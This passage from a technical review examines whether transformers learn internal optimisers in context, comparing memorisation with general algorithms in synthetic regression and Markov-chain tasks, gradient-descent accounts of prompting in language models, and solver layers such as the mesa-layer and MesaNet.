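Performance changed smoothly with the number of training tasks, $M$, so Raventós and colleagues located the threshold by training on more sequences from the same tasks. The extra training moved the network away from ridge regression when there were 16,384 tasks or fewer, and closer to it when there were 32,768 or more. A standard run contained 128 million sequences, or nearly 4,000 from each of 32,768 tasks, so the network had plenty of chances to memorise the tasks.

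One possible explanation is that the network stored the tasks imprecisely. To test this, the researchers blurred each stored vector in the memorising predictor into a Gaussian cloud and tuned the width of the clouds for new tasks. The network still outperformed this predictor. This helps with the earlier problem of distinguishing ridge regression from an average over a huge number of stored rules, because here the training data supplied only $M$ rules, and averaging them gives worse predictions than the network made. The comparison doesn't reveal how the network computed its answer.

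The threshold depended on the model and the training procedure as well as the data. It was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks in a four-layer network with half the width, and rose when this small network was made wider or deeper. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse. When Raventós and colleagues increased the dimension from 8 to 16 and then 32, using a larger network, the threshold roughly doubled each time. For the memorising predictor to come close to ridge regression, its stored tasks would have to cover every part of the space, and the number required grows exponentially with dimension.

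### How the data must grow with dimension

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, calculated such requirements for a single layer. The inputs have $d$ dimensions, each prompt has $\ell$ examples, and the training set contains $n$ prompts from $M$ tasks. Their theory applies when

$$\frac{\ell}{d},\qquad \frac{M}{d}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{n}{d^2}$$

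stay fixed as $d$ grows. A prompt needs on the order of $d$ examples to determine a $d$-dimensional rule, and the training set needs on the order of $d$ tasks to represent every direction that a rule can take. The layer has about $d^2$ weights to learn, so it needs a number of prompts proportional to $d^2$. Doubling the dimension therefore means doubling the context length and the number of tasks, but quadrupling the number of training prompts.

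To measure memorisation, Lu and colleagues subtracted the error on training tasks from the error on new ones. If $n/d^2$ and $\ell/d$ both become very large with a fixed ratio $c$ between them, this gap approaches

$$\Big(1-\frac{M}{d}\Big)\Big(1+\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,c\Big)$$

when $M<d$, and zero when $M>d$. Here $\rho$ is the noise variance and the noiseless labels have variance one. With little noise and half as many tasks as dimensions, the gap is about 0.5. This makes sense geometrically, because 50 task vectors in 100 dimensions leave 50 directions in which no training rule ever points. The layer does not learn to handle those directions, and they contain half of a typical new rule.

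This threshold of $d$ tasks is far below the 16,384 or more that Raventós and colleagues found for $d=8$, but the two thresholds measure different things. A single linear attention layer cannot store a list of tasks, so it cannot implement the memorising predictor and can only specialise in the directions that the tasks cover. A deep transformer can store individual tasks and retrieve them, and it stops doing so only when it is trained on far more tasks.

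The number of tasks may also be a poor measure of their diversity if they all lie in a few directions. Kwon (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, defines diversity by how little the subspaces containing the tasks overlap. In linear attention, greater diversity in this sense improves generalisation and shortens the initial period in which the loss barely falls.

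Too little training data causes a separate problem. Without regularisation, the error on new tasks peaks when $n$ is close to $d^2$, where the layer has just enough weights to fit every training prompt. A ridge penalty reduces the peak. Lu and colleagues found similar peaks in softmax transformers, at values of $n$ that grew roughly as $d^2$. A network with two blocks of attention and feed-forward layers began to generalise at slightly fewer than $d$ tasks. They trained all these networks repeatedly on a fixed set of prompts, and they doubt that the peak would occur in large language models, which rarely see the same data twice. Parts of the derivation are heuristic, although simulations support it.

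### In-context learning that fades

Raventós and colleagues' small network sometimes lost the general method it had learned. Below the threshold, its predictions first moved towards ridge regression, then away from it and towards the memorising predictor. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found a similar result in classification. They repeated Chan and colleagues' experiments with handwritten characters but trained for up to 50 million steps instead of 500,000. The ability to use new labels from the context emerged, peaked and then gradually disappeared, while the training loss kept falling.

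This was surprising because every training prompt contained examples of the query's class, so reading the label from the context was always enough. Singh and colleagues suggest that softmax attention never matches images perfectly, which leaves a small error that memorised labels can remove. Using more classes slowed the decline, and moderately uneven class frequencies postponed it, but deeper networks were no more stable. Penalising large weights seemed to prevent the decline throughout training. Applying the penalty only to the feed-forward layers or the image encoder also helped, but applying it only to attention did not. This fits the idea that memorised labels, stored mostly outside the attention layers, displace in-context learning.

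*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studies a two-layer network without feed-forward layers. Each prompt contained two labelled images and a query. The strategy that replaced in-context learning used both memory and the prompt. The network remembered which label belonged to the query, but it could produce that label only if it appeared in the prompt. To find out which strategy dominated, the researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt. Early in training the network gave the swapped label, and later it gave the original one.

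The two strategies shared most of their mechanism. In both, the second layer attended to a label and copied it to the output. In the first layer, attention shifted from the previous token, as an induction head requires, to the token's own position. When the researchers put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, those versions behaved much as before, except the ones from the very start of training.

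The sharing also helps in-context learning to form. Networks struggled to learn from data that only in-context learning could solve, but they learned quickly when given a second layer from the end of ordinary training. Singh and colleagues captured this combination of competition and cooperation in a small model with the loss

$$\big(\|a^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\|^2+\mu\big)\,\|d^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\|^2+\alpha\|a\otimes d\|^2 .$$

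The starred vectors are the targets, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of another. In-context learning needs $a$, $b$ and $c$, while its rival needs $d$, $b$ and $c$. The last term penalises having both $a$ and $d$. $d$ takes longer to learn because it has more entries than $a$, so $a$ forms first. But if $\mu$ is positive, only the rival can reduce the loss to zero, and $a$ eventually disappears.

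If $\mu = 0$, the faster strategy has no such disadvantage and should last. The researchers tested this by making the matching image in the prompt identical to the query, rather than a different drawing of the same character. In-context learning then persisted in both the small network and a 12-layer one, so it does not always disappear when memorisation is possible.

### Competition between algorithms

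Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, studied the same choice with discrete tokens. They trained two-layer transformers to predict every next token in sequences generated by a fixed set of 4 to 2,048 Markov chains, each with ten states and its own transition table. A network could use either the overall frequency of each state in the context or the frequencies of transitions between states. With either statistic, it could identify a stored chain or predict directly from the counts, which gives four possible algorithms.

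A weighted average of the four algorithms reproduced the trained networks' predictions almost perfectly. Park and colleagues fitted the weights using only sequences from training chains, then used them to predict the error on new chains. With 64 training chains, the network first used overall frequencies, then transition counts, and after about 1,000 steps it began to shift towards recognising stored chains. The fitted weights correctly predicted that the error on new chains would fall and then rise again. The training loss changed smoothly, so the switch was hard to see from the loss alone.

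A network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before transition counting appeared. With only two states per chain, the tables were so easy to store that transition counting did not appear even with 2,048 chains. The effect of width seems to conflict with the 2023 study of handwritten characters, in which wider networks kept their in-context ability for longer. Extra width may reduce interference between circuits but also speed up memorisation, and the balance could differ between the two tasks.

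Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to predict when a network would switch between memorising its training tasks and using a general method. They modelled the network's output as a weighted average of the predictions from these two methods. Memorisation gets more weight as training supplies more evidence that it fits the data better, but less weight when there are more tasks to store, because this makes it more complex. With three fitted constants, the model closely predicted the outputs of transformers trained on regression, classification and a simpler frequency-estimation task, including in conditions not used for the fit.

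The account explains why a network can learn a general method first and later replace it with memorisation. Memorisation has a lower loss but a high initial complexity penalty, which only long training outweighs. The account also predicts that the time before memorisation takes over grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, $M$, which Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed. In Raventós and colleagues' experiments, the time at which the network came closest to ridge regression grew only as about $M^{0.47}$, but that time marks the start of the drift towards memorisation, not the point at which memorisation takes over.

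Two papers from late 2026 describe similar dynamics in models simple enough to analyse. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) uses a model of documents with different topics. If there are enough tasks, the general solution comes first and later gives way to a specialised one. The general solution lasts longer when there are more tasks. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds that test error rises during training when there are few tasks but falls steadily when there are many.

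### The circuits behind the phases

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked for the circuits that produce the outputs predicted by Park and colleagues' four algorithms. They used the same task, with $K$ chains of ten states, and two-layer transformers with a feed-forward layer after each attention layer. To trace a circuit, they replaced the signal along one connection at a time with its average value and measured how much the predictions changed.

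At first, all the networks predicted from the overall frequencies of the states. The first attention layer averaged over the sequence, and a feed-forward layer turned the average into a prediction. Their later development depended on the number of chains.

| Number of chains | Next stage | After much longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Recognises stored chains from state frequencies | Recognises them from transitions |
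| About 94 to 7,000 | Counts transitions | Recognises stored chains from transitions |
| Above about 7,000 | Counts transitions | Probably continues to count transitions |

An induction head does the counting. To recognise a stored chain from its transitions, the networks used a different circuit, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. The first attention layer again copies the previous state, and the first feed-forward layer converts each pair of neighbouring states into a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i)$. The second attention layer then averages these vectors instead of searching for matches, and the second feed-forward layer, $\psi$, combines the average with the current state to give the next-state probabilities:

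$$\varphi_n = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i), \qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n,\varphi_n).$$

The average $\varphi_n$ is called a task vector. The function $\lambda$ has to be nonlinear. For example, the sequences A A B B A and A B A B A have different transitions, but in both, A and B each come first in two pairs of adjacent states and second in two. If $\lambda$ added a vector for the earlier state to one for the later state, the two sequences would have the same average.

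To test this account, the researchers took the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the first chain's transition table. This shows that later layers use the vector, which a probe alone could not show. Results from linear decoders also suggested that the vector represents the probability of each stored chain rather than the observed transition counts. These probabilities are the discrete equivalent of the weights in the memorising predictor for regression.

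### Why there are two boundaries

The boundary at 94 chains arises because memorisation and an induction head compete during training, much as they did in Reddy's earlier study of classification. The induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, but memorisation takes longer with more chains, and whichever circuit develops faster slows the other. Near the boundary, the outcome can depend on chance. Of 64 networks trained on 94 chains from different random starts, some formed an induction head early and others had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

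Gibson and colleagues shifted the boundary between memorising and counting by changing how fast each circuit formed. Slowing the learning of previous-token attention, without changing what the network could compute, roughly doubled the number of chains above which the model counted rather than memorised. Speeding up memorisation by giving the second feed-forward layer the identity of the current chain raised that number about tenfold. Both results support the idea of a race between the two circuits, since a pure limit on storage would not depend on how fast the induction head formed.

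They also explained why the induction head forms reliably. In a simplified attention-only model, the head depends mainly on two numbers: the strength $\delta$ of attention to the previous state and the strength $\beta$ of matching. As in Reddy's simplified loss, neither helps much at first without the other. But with ten states, random Markov chains return to the state of two steps earlier about 10.8 per cent of the time, rather than the 10 per cent expected by chance. This gives $\delta$ a small push in the right direction, and a similar statistical effect pushes $\beta$. As the theory predicted, removing the short-range correlation that pushes $\delta$ made it grow as the square of training time instead of in proportion to it. The predicted formation times also held in transformers trained with simple gradient descent, but not with more sophisticated optimisers and positional encodings.

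The second boundary, at about 7,000 chains, seems to be a limit on storage. As $K$ approached this number, the time networks spent counting transitions before they began to memorise grew very rapidly. No finite experiment can show that a network would never memorise, so the estimate comes from extrapolating that growth. A separate extrapolation from the share of chains memorised gives about 5,000.

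In a simplified version of the task recognition circuit, the limit grew roughly exponentially with the size of the task vector, until the vector was large enough to hold all 100 transition probabilities. Removing one hidden layer from the decoder cut the limit by a factor of ten, while a deeper encoder made almost no difference. Turning a chain's identity into the right transition table is therefore harder than identifying the chain.

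With a large enough task vector and enough chains, the same circuit, still without an induction head, stopped memorising and learned to predict new chains almost as well as transition counting. So finding a task recognition circuit does not prove that a network has memorised its tasks, and tests on new tasks are still necessary.

### What it means to say that a model has an optimiser

Given these results, a claim that a transformer has an internal optimiser has to specify the number of training tasks, the size of the model and the point in training. In Gibson and colleagues' experiments, a transformer trained on 1,000 chains would first learn a procedure that works on any chain, and later switch to recognising the chains it had memorised. The same architecture trained on 50 chains would probably never learn the general procedure. A larger network could memorise a set of tasks that a smaller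 one has to handle with a general method.

Von Oswald and colleagues' main experiments use a new matrix for every sequence, the condition most favourable to learning a general algorithm. We cannot infer from their evidence for gradient-based regression what the same networks would do if trained on 100 matrices.

Hubinger and colleagues' argument for mesa-optimisers is that optimising at run time becomes more advantageous as the number of situations grows. This fits the storage limit at 7,000 chains well. It doesn't predict that a network trained on 94 chains can settle on one method because it was quicker to learn, or that a general method can appear first and then vanish while the training loss continues to improve.

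A network can learn a general method without learning to optimise. The induction head in the Markov-chain networks counts transitions, and calling that optimisation adds little. Raventós and colleagues showed that their networks made nearly the same predictions as ridge regression on new tasks, but they did not look for gradient steps inside the networks.

Memorisation can resemble optimisation. The memorising predictor scores every stored task by its squared error on the context and favours the best. This is arguably closer than a single gradient step to the search through a space of possibilities in the 2019 definition, although the search covers only the training tasks. A network may not implement the predictor as a search, however. The task recognition head averages pair vectors and decodes the result, and there is no sign that it scores the chains one by one.

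## Evidence from language models and from layers with a built-in solver

Most of the evidence for optimisation in context comes from small transformers trained on synthetic data, where researchers chose the problem and could write down its loss. In a prompt such as "France: Paris, Spain: Madrid, Germany:", it is much less clear what the inputs and targets of a regression would be. A language model has usually learned the capital of Germany in training, so the examples may only need to indicate that the task is to name capitals. Researchers have looked for gradient descent in language models mainly by comparing the effect of examples in a prompt with the effect of training on the same examples. Others have built an optimiser into the network and measured whether it helps.

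### Attention as implicit fine-tuning

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, proposed that attending to examples in a prompt amounts to fine-tuning the model on them. They started from a fact about linear layers. When gradient descent trains a layer with weights $W_0$, each example adds the product of an error signal $e_i$ and an input $x_i$. The trained layer's output for a new input $x$ is therefore

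$$\Big(W_0 + \sum_i e_i x_i^\top\Big)x = W_0x + \sum_i e_i\,(x_i^\top x).$$

The last sum is linear attention, with the error signals as values, the old inputs as keys and the new input as the query.

Dai and colleagues then ran the argument backwards. Without the softmax, the attention output for a query $q$ splits into a part from the query's own text and a part from the examples:

$$W_{\text{zero}}\,q + \Big(\sum_i (W_v x_i)(W_k x_i)^\top\Big)q .$$

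They interpret the sum in brackets as a weight update and the values $W_vx_i$ as "meta-gradients".

The algebra is correct for linear attention, but it does not show that every linear attention layer takes a useful gradient step. In the first formula, $e_i$ comes from the gradient of a loss, whereas $W_vx_i$ in the second is the value matrix's output and need not be the gradient of anything useful. Even a layer with random weights has meta-gradients in this sense. The few-shot construction described earlier does take a gradient step on squared error, because its value matrix computes the residual $\Phi_0x_i - y_i$.

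The case for implicit fine-tuning therefore depends on the experiments. Dai and colleagues used two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and six text classification datasets. They gave each model up to 32 examples in the prompt. Separately, they fine-tuned the model on the same examples in the same order, for a single pass, changing only the key and value matrices. The table shows averages over the six datasets.

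| Measure | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the errors corrected by fine-tuning that the prompt also corrected | 86% | 89% | None |
| Cosine similarity between the two changes in attention output | 0.19 | 0.23 | About 0 for random changes |
| Cosine similarity between attention scores on the query's text | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.34 and 0.36 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation between attention to example tokens | 0.19 | 0.21 | About 0 for random attention |

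Any accurate method would score highly on the first measure, however it works, because it would correct most errors. On the film-review dataset SST-2, the smaller model was right on 70.5 per cent of sentences without examples and 92.7 per cent with them, so the prompt must have corrected at least three quarters of the original errors. The errors that fine-tuning also corrected were probably among the easier ones.

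The other similarities are well above chance but low. A cosine of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees, while two identical updates would have a cosine of 1. Random changes are also a weak baseline, because they rarely improve a model. Two changes that both improve a model's sentiment classification could easily be more similar to each other than to random changes, even if they arose in unrelated ways.

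Dai and colleagues also used their interpretation to try to improve attention. They added a weighted average of past values to each attention output, with more weight on recent tokens, by analogy with momentum in gradient descent. In language models with 350 million parameters, this raised average accuracy on six tasks from 51.9 to 54.7 per cent. But they note that favouring recent tokens is already known to help language models, so the improvement is weak support for the analogy with gradient descent.

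### Untrained networks and the direction of information

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found a flaw in the second measure. Dai and colleagues had rescaled every attention output to the same length before subtracting the original output, which can make unrelated changes look similar.

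Suppose the original output is $z$, and the prompt and fine-tuning add random vectors $r$ and $r'$. Let both have three times the squared length of $z$, and let all three vectors be perpendicular. After rescaling, the two changes are proportional to $r - z$ and $r' - z$. They share the term $-z$, so their cosine is

$$\frac{\|z\|^2}{2\|z\|\cdot 2\|z\|} = 0.25 .$$

Pure noise would then score higher than the averages in the table. The real changes may not be this large, but without the rescaling, the average similarity still fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

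Deutch and colleagues then applied the measures to a network with random weights. Such a network cannot learn from examples, so any similarity it shows cannot come from a learned optimiser. Averaged over five datasets, the similarity of attention outputs was about 0.09 for both the trained and the untrained network. The third measure, which they had corrected to compare changes in attention scores instead of the scores themselves, averaged 0.22 for the trained network and 0.15 for the untrained one, although which network scored higher varied between datasets. Most of the similarity, though not all, therefore did not depend on training.

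They also pointed out that information flows differently in the two procedures. When a transformer processes a prompt, the output of layer 5 depends only on the layers below it, but when gradient descent updates layer 5, the gradient depends on every layer above it because it is passed back from the loss. A single forward pass has no obvious way to supply that information.

To see whether this mattered, Deutch and colleagues designed a version of fine-tuning without it. They predicted the next token from each layer's output and updated that layer to improve only that prediction. The similarity of attention outputs rose from 0.102 to 0.167, and that of changes in attention scores from 0.267 to 0.336. These values are still low, and they could not rule out other causes for the increase, such as the new method's much larger gradients.

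Researchers disagree partly because they use "gradient descent" in two senses. Dai and colleagues compare prompting with gradient descent on the weights of the whole language model, which Deutch and colleagues call the strong correspondence. In the synthetic experiments, gradient descent updates a small model held in the activations, such as a linear regression. This model's gradient is simple enough for attention to compute and needs no information from later layers. Evidence against the strong correspondence does not count against the weaker claim that transformers update a small model in their activations.

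### Differences in behaviour

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) first questioned whether the theory could apply to language models. The networks in the few-shot experiments were trained directly on the kind of regression problem they were later tested on. A language model instead trains on ordinary text, and its ability to learn from examples is a by-product.

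Their objection to the constructed weights is less convincing, because many different sets of weights can implement the same algorithm. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, the few-shot construction would make more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in the query and key matrices zero, and the real matrices are nowhere near as sparse. But if we rotated all the token vectors and adjusted the matrices to match, the network would carry out exactly the same gradient step with hardly any zeros. Shen and colleagues also found that another model's weights kept changing late in training while its in-context accuracy stayed about the same. This rules out a single required set of weights, but the model could still have been using the same algorithm throughout.

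Their behavioural tests are more informative. If two algorithms are equivalent, changing the order of the examples must affect both in the same way. Full-batch gradient descent adds up the gradients from all the examples, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the same eight news-classification examples in ten different orders, and the model's output probabilities varied considerably.

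Deutch and colleagues replied that order does matter when gradient descent takes the examples one at a time, as it did in Dai and colleagues' fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues had tested two such methods and found them much less sensitive to order than prompting. However, they fine-tuned for up to 200 passes and measured sensitivity only every 20 passes, and sensitivity declined as training went on, so a single pass would have been a fairer comparison.

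Order sensitivity is not strong evidence against an internal optimiser either, because Ding and colleagues' causal stack of gradient-descent layers also favours the latest examples. The test does show that an algorithm that treats all examples equally, such as the least-squares fit in von Oswald and colleagues' second construction, cannot fully explain what LLaMA-7B does.

Another possible test is to change the rule partway through a prompt, since a model fitted to all the examples would have trouble adjusting. Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) tried this in *When Context Sticks* and found that linear examples worsened later predictions for a quadratic rule. But they trained small transformers on synthetic regression and caution against drawing quantitative conclusions about large language models.

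Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on one to eight examples from four datasets and compared its ten most probable next tokens with those of the prompted model. The prompted model's outputs for different orders of the same examples agreed more with each other than the outputs for any order agreed with those of the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. On news classification, its accuracy was 42 per cent with eight examples and 69 per cent with 512.

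Shen and colleagues looked for a smaller internal model by repeating the test while training only the value matrix of one layer, and they found similar gaps. This still doesn't test the weaker correspondence, because it trains part of the language model on its usual loss, whereas the internal regression would have its own loss and would update a model held in the activations. They acknowledge that they could not search every possible sub-model.

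More recently, *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (Zhang, Choshen and Andreas, 2025) also found that prompting and training have very different effects in an ordinary language model. After a little training to accustom it to the question format, Llama 3.2 1B answered 87.7 per cent of reading-comprehension questions correctly with the passage in the prompt. When the model was instead updated with one gradient step on the passage and answered without it in the prompt, accuracy was 47.3 per cent. Zhang and colleagues raised this to 58.6 per cent by training the starting weights specifically to make such a step more effective, or to 72.0 per cent when they restricted the updates to low-rank matrices.

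### Similar results from different methods

Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, show why similarity between a prompted model and a trained one is weak evidence about mechanism. They prompted Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, with 16 examples of each of six tasks: antonyms, capitals, past tenses, English-to-French translation, doubling a number and adding seven. Its accuracy averaged 89.3 per cent. They also changed the model's weights so that it could do the tasks without examples in the prompt, either by fine-tuning or by having a much stronger AI model edit the weights without using gradients.

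The fine-tuned models matched the prompted model's output on 81 to 83 per cent of test items, and the edited models did so on 83 to 85 per cent. Skianis and Likas also measured how each method shifted the activations at the final token. After the last layer, the cosine similarity to the shift caused by the prompt was 0.72 to 0.82 for fine-tuning and 0.67 to 0.87 for editing. These values are much higher than Dai and colleagues', although the two measures are not directly comparable. Gradient descent and direct editing are very different procedures, but both produced models close to the prompted one because all three solved the task.

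The methods diverged in accuracy when Skianis and Likas reworded the query in a question-and-answer format. Accuracy was 89 per cent with examples in the prompt, 48 per cent for a model with a fine-tuned rank-one update (one that adds the product of two vectors to a matrix), and 13 per cent for the models edited by one of the AI systems. The examples in a prompt can include the new wording, whereas the weight changes had been fitted to the old wording.

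In 89 of 138 runs, the AI editors' main strategy was to add a task vector, which is the shift that the examples cause in the model's activations. A simple script that added one constant vector scored 85 to 90 per cent on antonyms, capitals and past tenses. It scored only 48 per cent on translation and less than 1 per cent on the arithmetic tasks, although the prompted model scored more than 80 per cent on both.

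For the first three tasks, the examples seem mainly to identify something the model can already do. This is closer to the task recognition circuit in the Markov-chain experiments than to fitting a new rule. The failure on arithmetic means only that a single constant vector is not enough. These results do not show whether the model inferred the rule by gradient descent, by recognising a familiar operation or in some other way.

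### Rewriting a prompt as a change to the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved a more general result than Dai and colleagues', without removing the softmax. In a transformer block, the attention output goes into a feed-forward network that begins by multiplying it by a matrix $W$. Let $a$ be the attention output for a query with no context, and $a+\delta$ the output with the context. The block will behave the same way without the context if we replace $W$ with $W+\Delta W$, where

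$$(W+\Delta W)\,a = W(a+\delta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta W\,a = W\delta .$$

Many matrices satisfy this. The one with the smallest sum of squared entries is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2},$$

which has rank one. This simple version leaves out the skip connections of a real block, which Dherin and colleagues handle by adding a vector update.

In one dimension, suppose $W = 3$, $a = 2$ and $\delta = 1$. With the context, the result is $3\times3 = 9$. Without it, changing the weight by $\Delta W = 1.5$ gives the same result, $4.5\times2 = 9$. For another query with $a = 4$ and $\delta = 1$, the required change is 0.75. The weight change therefore depends on the query, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all queries.

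Dherin and colleagues also describe the updates as gradient descent. As the context grows one token at a time, the equivalent weights form a sequence $W_0, W_1, W_2, \dots$, and each change is a gradient step on a loss that is linear in $W$. But any sequence of weights can be described this way. If a weight goes from 3 to 4.5 and then to 4.1, the first change is a step of size one on the loss $-1.5W$, and the second is a step of size one on $0.4W$. These losses have no minimum, and we can write them down only after we know the changes. Dherin and colleagues themselves say the gradient form is a purely algebraic consequence of adding up the updates.

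The charge of vacuity from the dispute over definitions does apply here. Unlike the hypothesis that a network reduces $L_t$, which could turn out to be false, the rank-one identity is true of any prompt and any weights, including random ones. It still holds if a recurrent network replaces attention, so we cannot use it to determine whether a particular model optimises anything.

The identity can be useful alongside other evidence. Dherin and colleagues show that if attention is linear and the weights take a special form, the implicit update becomes one gradient step on squared error. They also trained transformers on linear regression and found that the implicit updates reduced the error much as explicit fine-tuning did and pointed in similar directions. This agrees with the earlier synthetic results, but the networks were trained for regression. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple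 Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the identity to every position, to later blocks and to layer normalisation. They too tested it on linear regression and left large models for later work.

Skianis and Likas included a rank-one update based on this theory among their baselines. They wrote it into the weights, so it had to be the same for every query. It averaged 12.8 per cent, compared with 88.2 per cent for a fine-tuned rank-one update to a single matrix. One fixed rank-one change can therefore work quite well on these tasks, but their version of the implicit update did not. The result is consistent with the theorem, which allows a different change for every query, and Dherin and colleagues' own method of fitting one update to many queries might do better.

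Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, make a related argument about prompts that contain a model's earlier attempts and their scores. They construct attention weights that combine the attempts in proportion to their scores, much like REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The construction matches REINFORCE exactly only under simplifying conditions and, like the first constructions for regression, shows only what attention can express.

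### The mesa-layer

Instead of looking for an optimiser in a trained network, von Oswald and colleagues also built one into an attention layer. Their mesa-layer uses ordinary queries, keys and values, but treats each key as the input of a regression and its value as the target. At position $t$ it finds the matrix that minimises

$$\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{t}\|v_i - \Phi k_i\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2\lambda}\|\Phi\|^2$$

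and applies it to the query. This is ridge regression, with the solution

$$\Phi_t = B_tR_t, \qquad B_t = \sum_{i=1}^t v_ik_i^\top, \qquad R_t = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^t k_ik_i^\top + \tfrac1\lambda I\Big)^{-1}.$$

Each head learns its own penalty, $1/\lambda$, during training. Linear attention would output $B_tq_t$, so $R_t$ is the new part. If $\lambda$ is very small, $R_t$ is close to $\lambda I$, and the layer reduces to linear attention apart from a constant factor.

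Inverting an $n\times n$ matrix from scratch takes on the order of $n^3$ operations, which would be expensive at every position. But each new key adds only $k_tk_t^\top$ to the matrix, and the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse from the old one:

$$R_t = R_{t-1} - \frac{uu^\top}{1+c}, \qquad u = R_{t-1}k_t, \qquad c = k_t^\top u, \qquad R_0 = \lambda I .$$

To check it, multiply the right-hand side by $R_{t-1}^{-1}+k_tk_t^\top$, the matrix that $R_t$ should invert. Since $R_{t-1}^{-1}u = k_t$, the product is

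$$I + k_tu^\top - \frac{(1+c)\,k_tu^\top}{1+c} = I .$$

The update takes on the order of $n^2$ operations.

For the sequence 1, 0.8, 0.64 and a penalty of 0.01, $R$ goes from 100 to 0.990 and then to 0.606. $B$ is 1.312 as before, so the fitted multiplier is 0.795 and the forecast is 0.509, close to the correct 0.512. The preconditioning construction took three steps to reach the same value.

The mesa-layer still needs each token to contain an input and its target, so Von Oswald and colleagues placed it above a softmax layer, which could bind the tokens. Probing showed that this two-layer network learned to bind them much as the seven-layer transformers had. Networks made only of mesa-layers generally did worse than the combination.

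### One step per token

DeltaNet, an earlier design, also fits a linear model inside the layer but takes only one gradient step at each position. If the step uses only the newest pair, the update is

$$\Phi_t = \Phi_{t-1} + \beta\,(v_t - \Phi_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top ,$$

where $\beta$ is a step size. The layer first checks what the current model predicts for the new key, then corrects part of the error. This is cheaper than solving the whole regression, but the result depends on the order of the pairs.

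The table compares the layers on the same sequence and on a prompt in which the input 1 appears twice with different labels. The step size is 0.5 and the ridge penalty is 0.01.

| Layer | Forecast after 1, 0.8, 0.64 | Labels 1, then 3 | Labels 3, then 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 0.420 | 2 | 2 |
| One step per token | 0.338 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Mesa-layer | 0.509 | 1.99 | 1.99 |

Linear attention gives the exact average of the two labels only because a step size of 0.5 happens to be right for two inputs of size one. With four such examples and the same step size, its prediction would be twice the average. The mesa-layer adjusts to the number and size of the inputs, and gives old and new examples equal weight. DeltaNet gives more weight to recent examples, which is a drawback if the rule stays the same but could help if the rule changes.

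### MesaNet

The recursive formula makes training inefficient because the layer must calculate $R_1$ before $R_2$, and $R_2$ before $R_3$, while modern hardware is efficient when it processes many positions at once. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) replaced the recursion with a method that can process chunks of the sequence in parallel.

The layer doesn't actually need the whole inverse, only its product with the query. MesaNet finds $z = R_tq_t$ by solving the equation

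$$\Big(\sum_{i=1}^t k_ik_i^\top + \tfrac1\lambda I\Big)z = q_t$$

with the conjugate gradient method. This improves an estimate of $z$ step by step, as the preconditioning layers in the earlier construction do, but it works out each step size from the data and chooses directions that do not undo earlier progress. With exact arithmetic, it needs at most $n$ steps in $n$ dimensions. The layer then multiplies $z$ by $B_t$ to get its output.

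In experiments with models of up to a billion parameters, MesaNet predicted text better than earlier recurrent networks and scored higher on benchmarks, especially on tasks that require understanding a long context. Recurrent networks such as DeltaNet and Mamba compress the past into a state of fixed size, whereas an ordinary transformer's memory use grows with the length of its input. MesaNet keeps the fixed-size state but needs more computation at inference time because it solves a regression problem at every position.

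These results are on real text, at a far larger scale than the synthetic experiments. They show that solving least squares inside a network helps it model language, at least compared with other recurrent designs that solve the same kind of problem only approximately.

### Why a useful solver is indirect evidence

Von Oswald and colleagues introduced the mesa-layer partly to test their hypothesis that ordinary transformers use many layers to approximate a least-squares solution. If they do, a layer that computes the solution exactly should improve them. But the layer might help just as much if they don't, because it would supply a procedure they lack, so good performance would not distinguish the two cases. Bad performance would not settle the question either, since the exact solver might be hard to train or might duplicate what the other layers already do.

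The comparison in MesaNet is also with recurrent networks. Its advantage over DeltaNet suggests that a better solver makes better use of a fixed-size memory. Softmax attention keeps every key and value and can look up individual tokens, so an ordinary transformer may have less need for a compressed linear model. The mesa-layer also stores a sum of key products, which linear attention and DeltaNet do not, and this could explain some of the gain.

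Nor does the layer's formula tell us what the network uses it for. Training sets the keys and values, and therefore decides which regression problem the layer solves. If the keys were one-hot tokens and the values were the tokens that followed them, the mesa-layer would output

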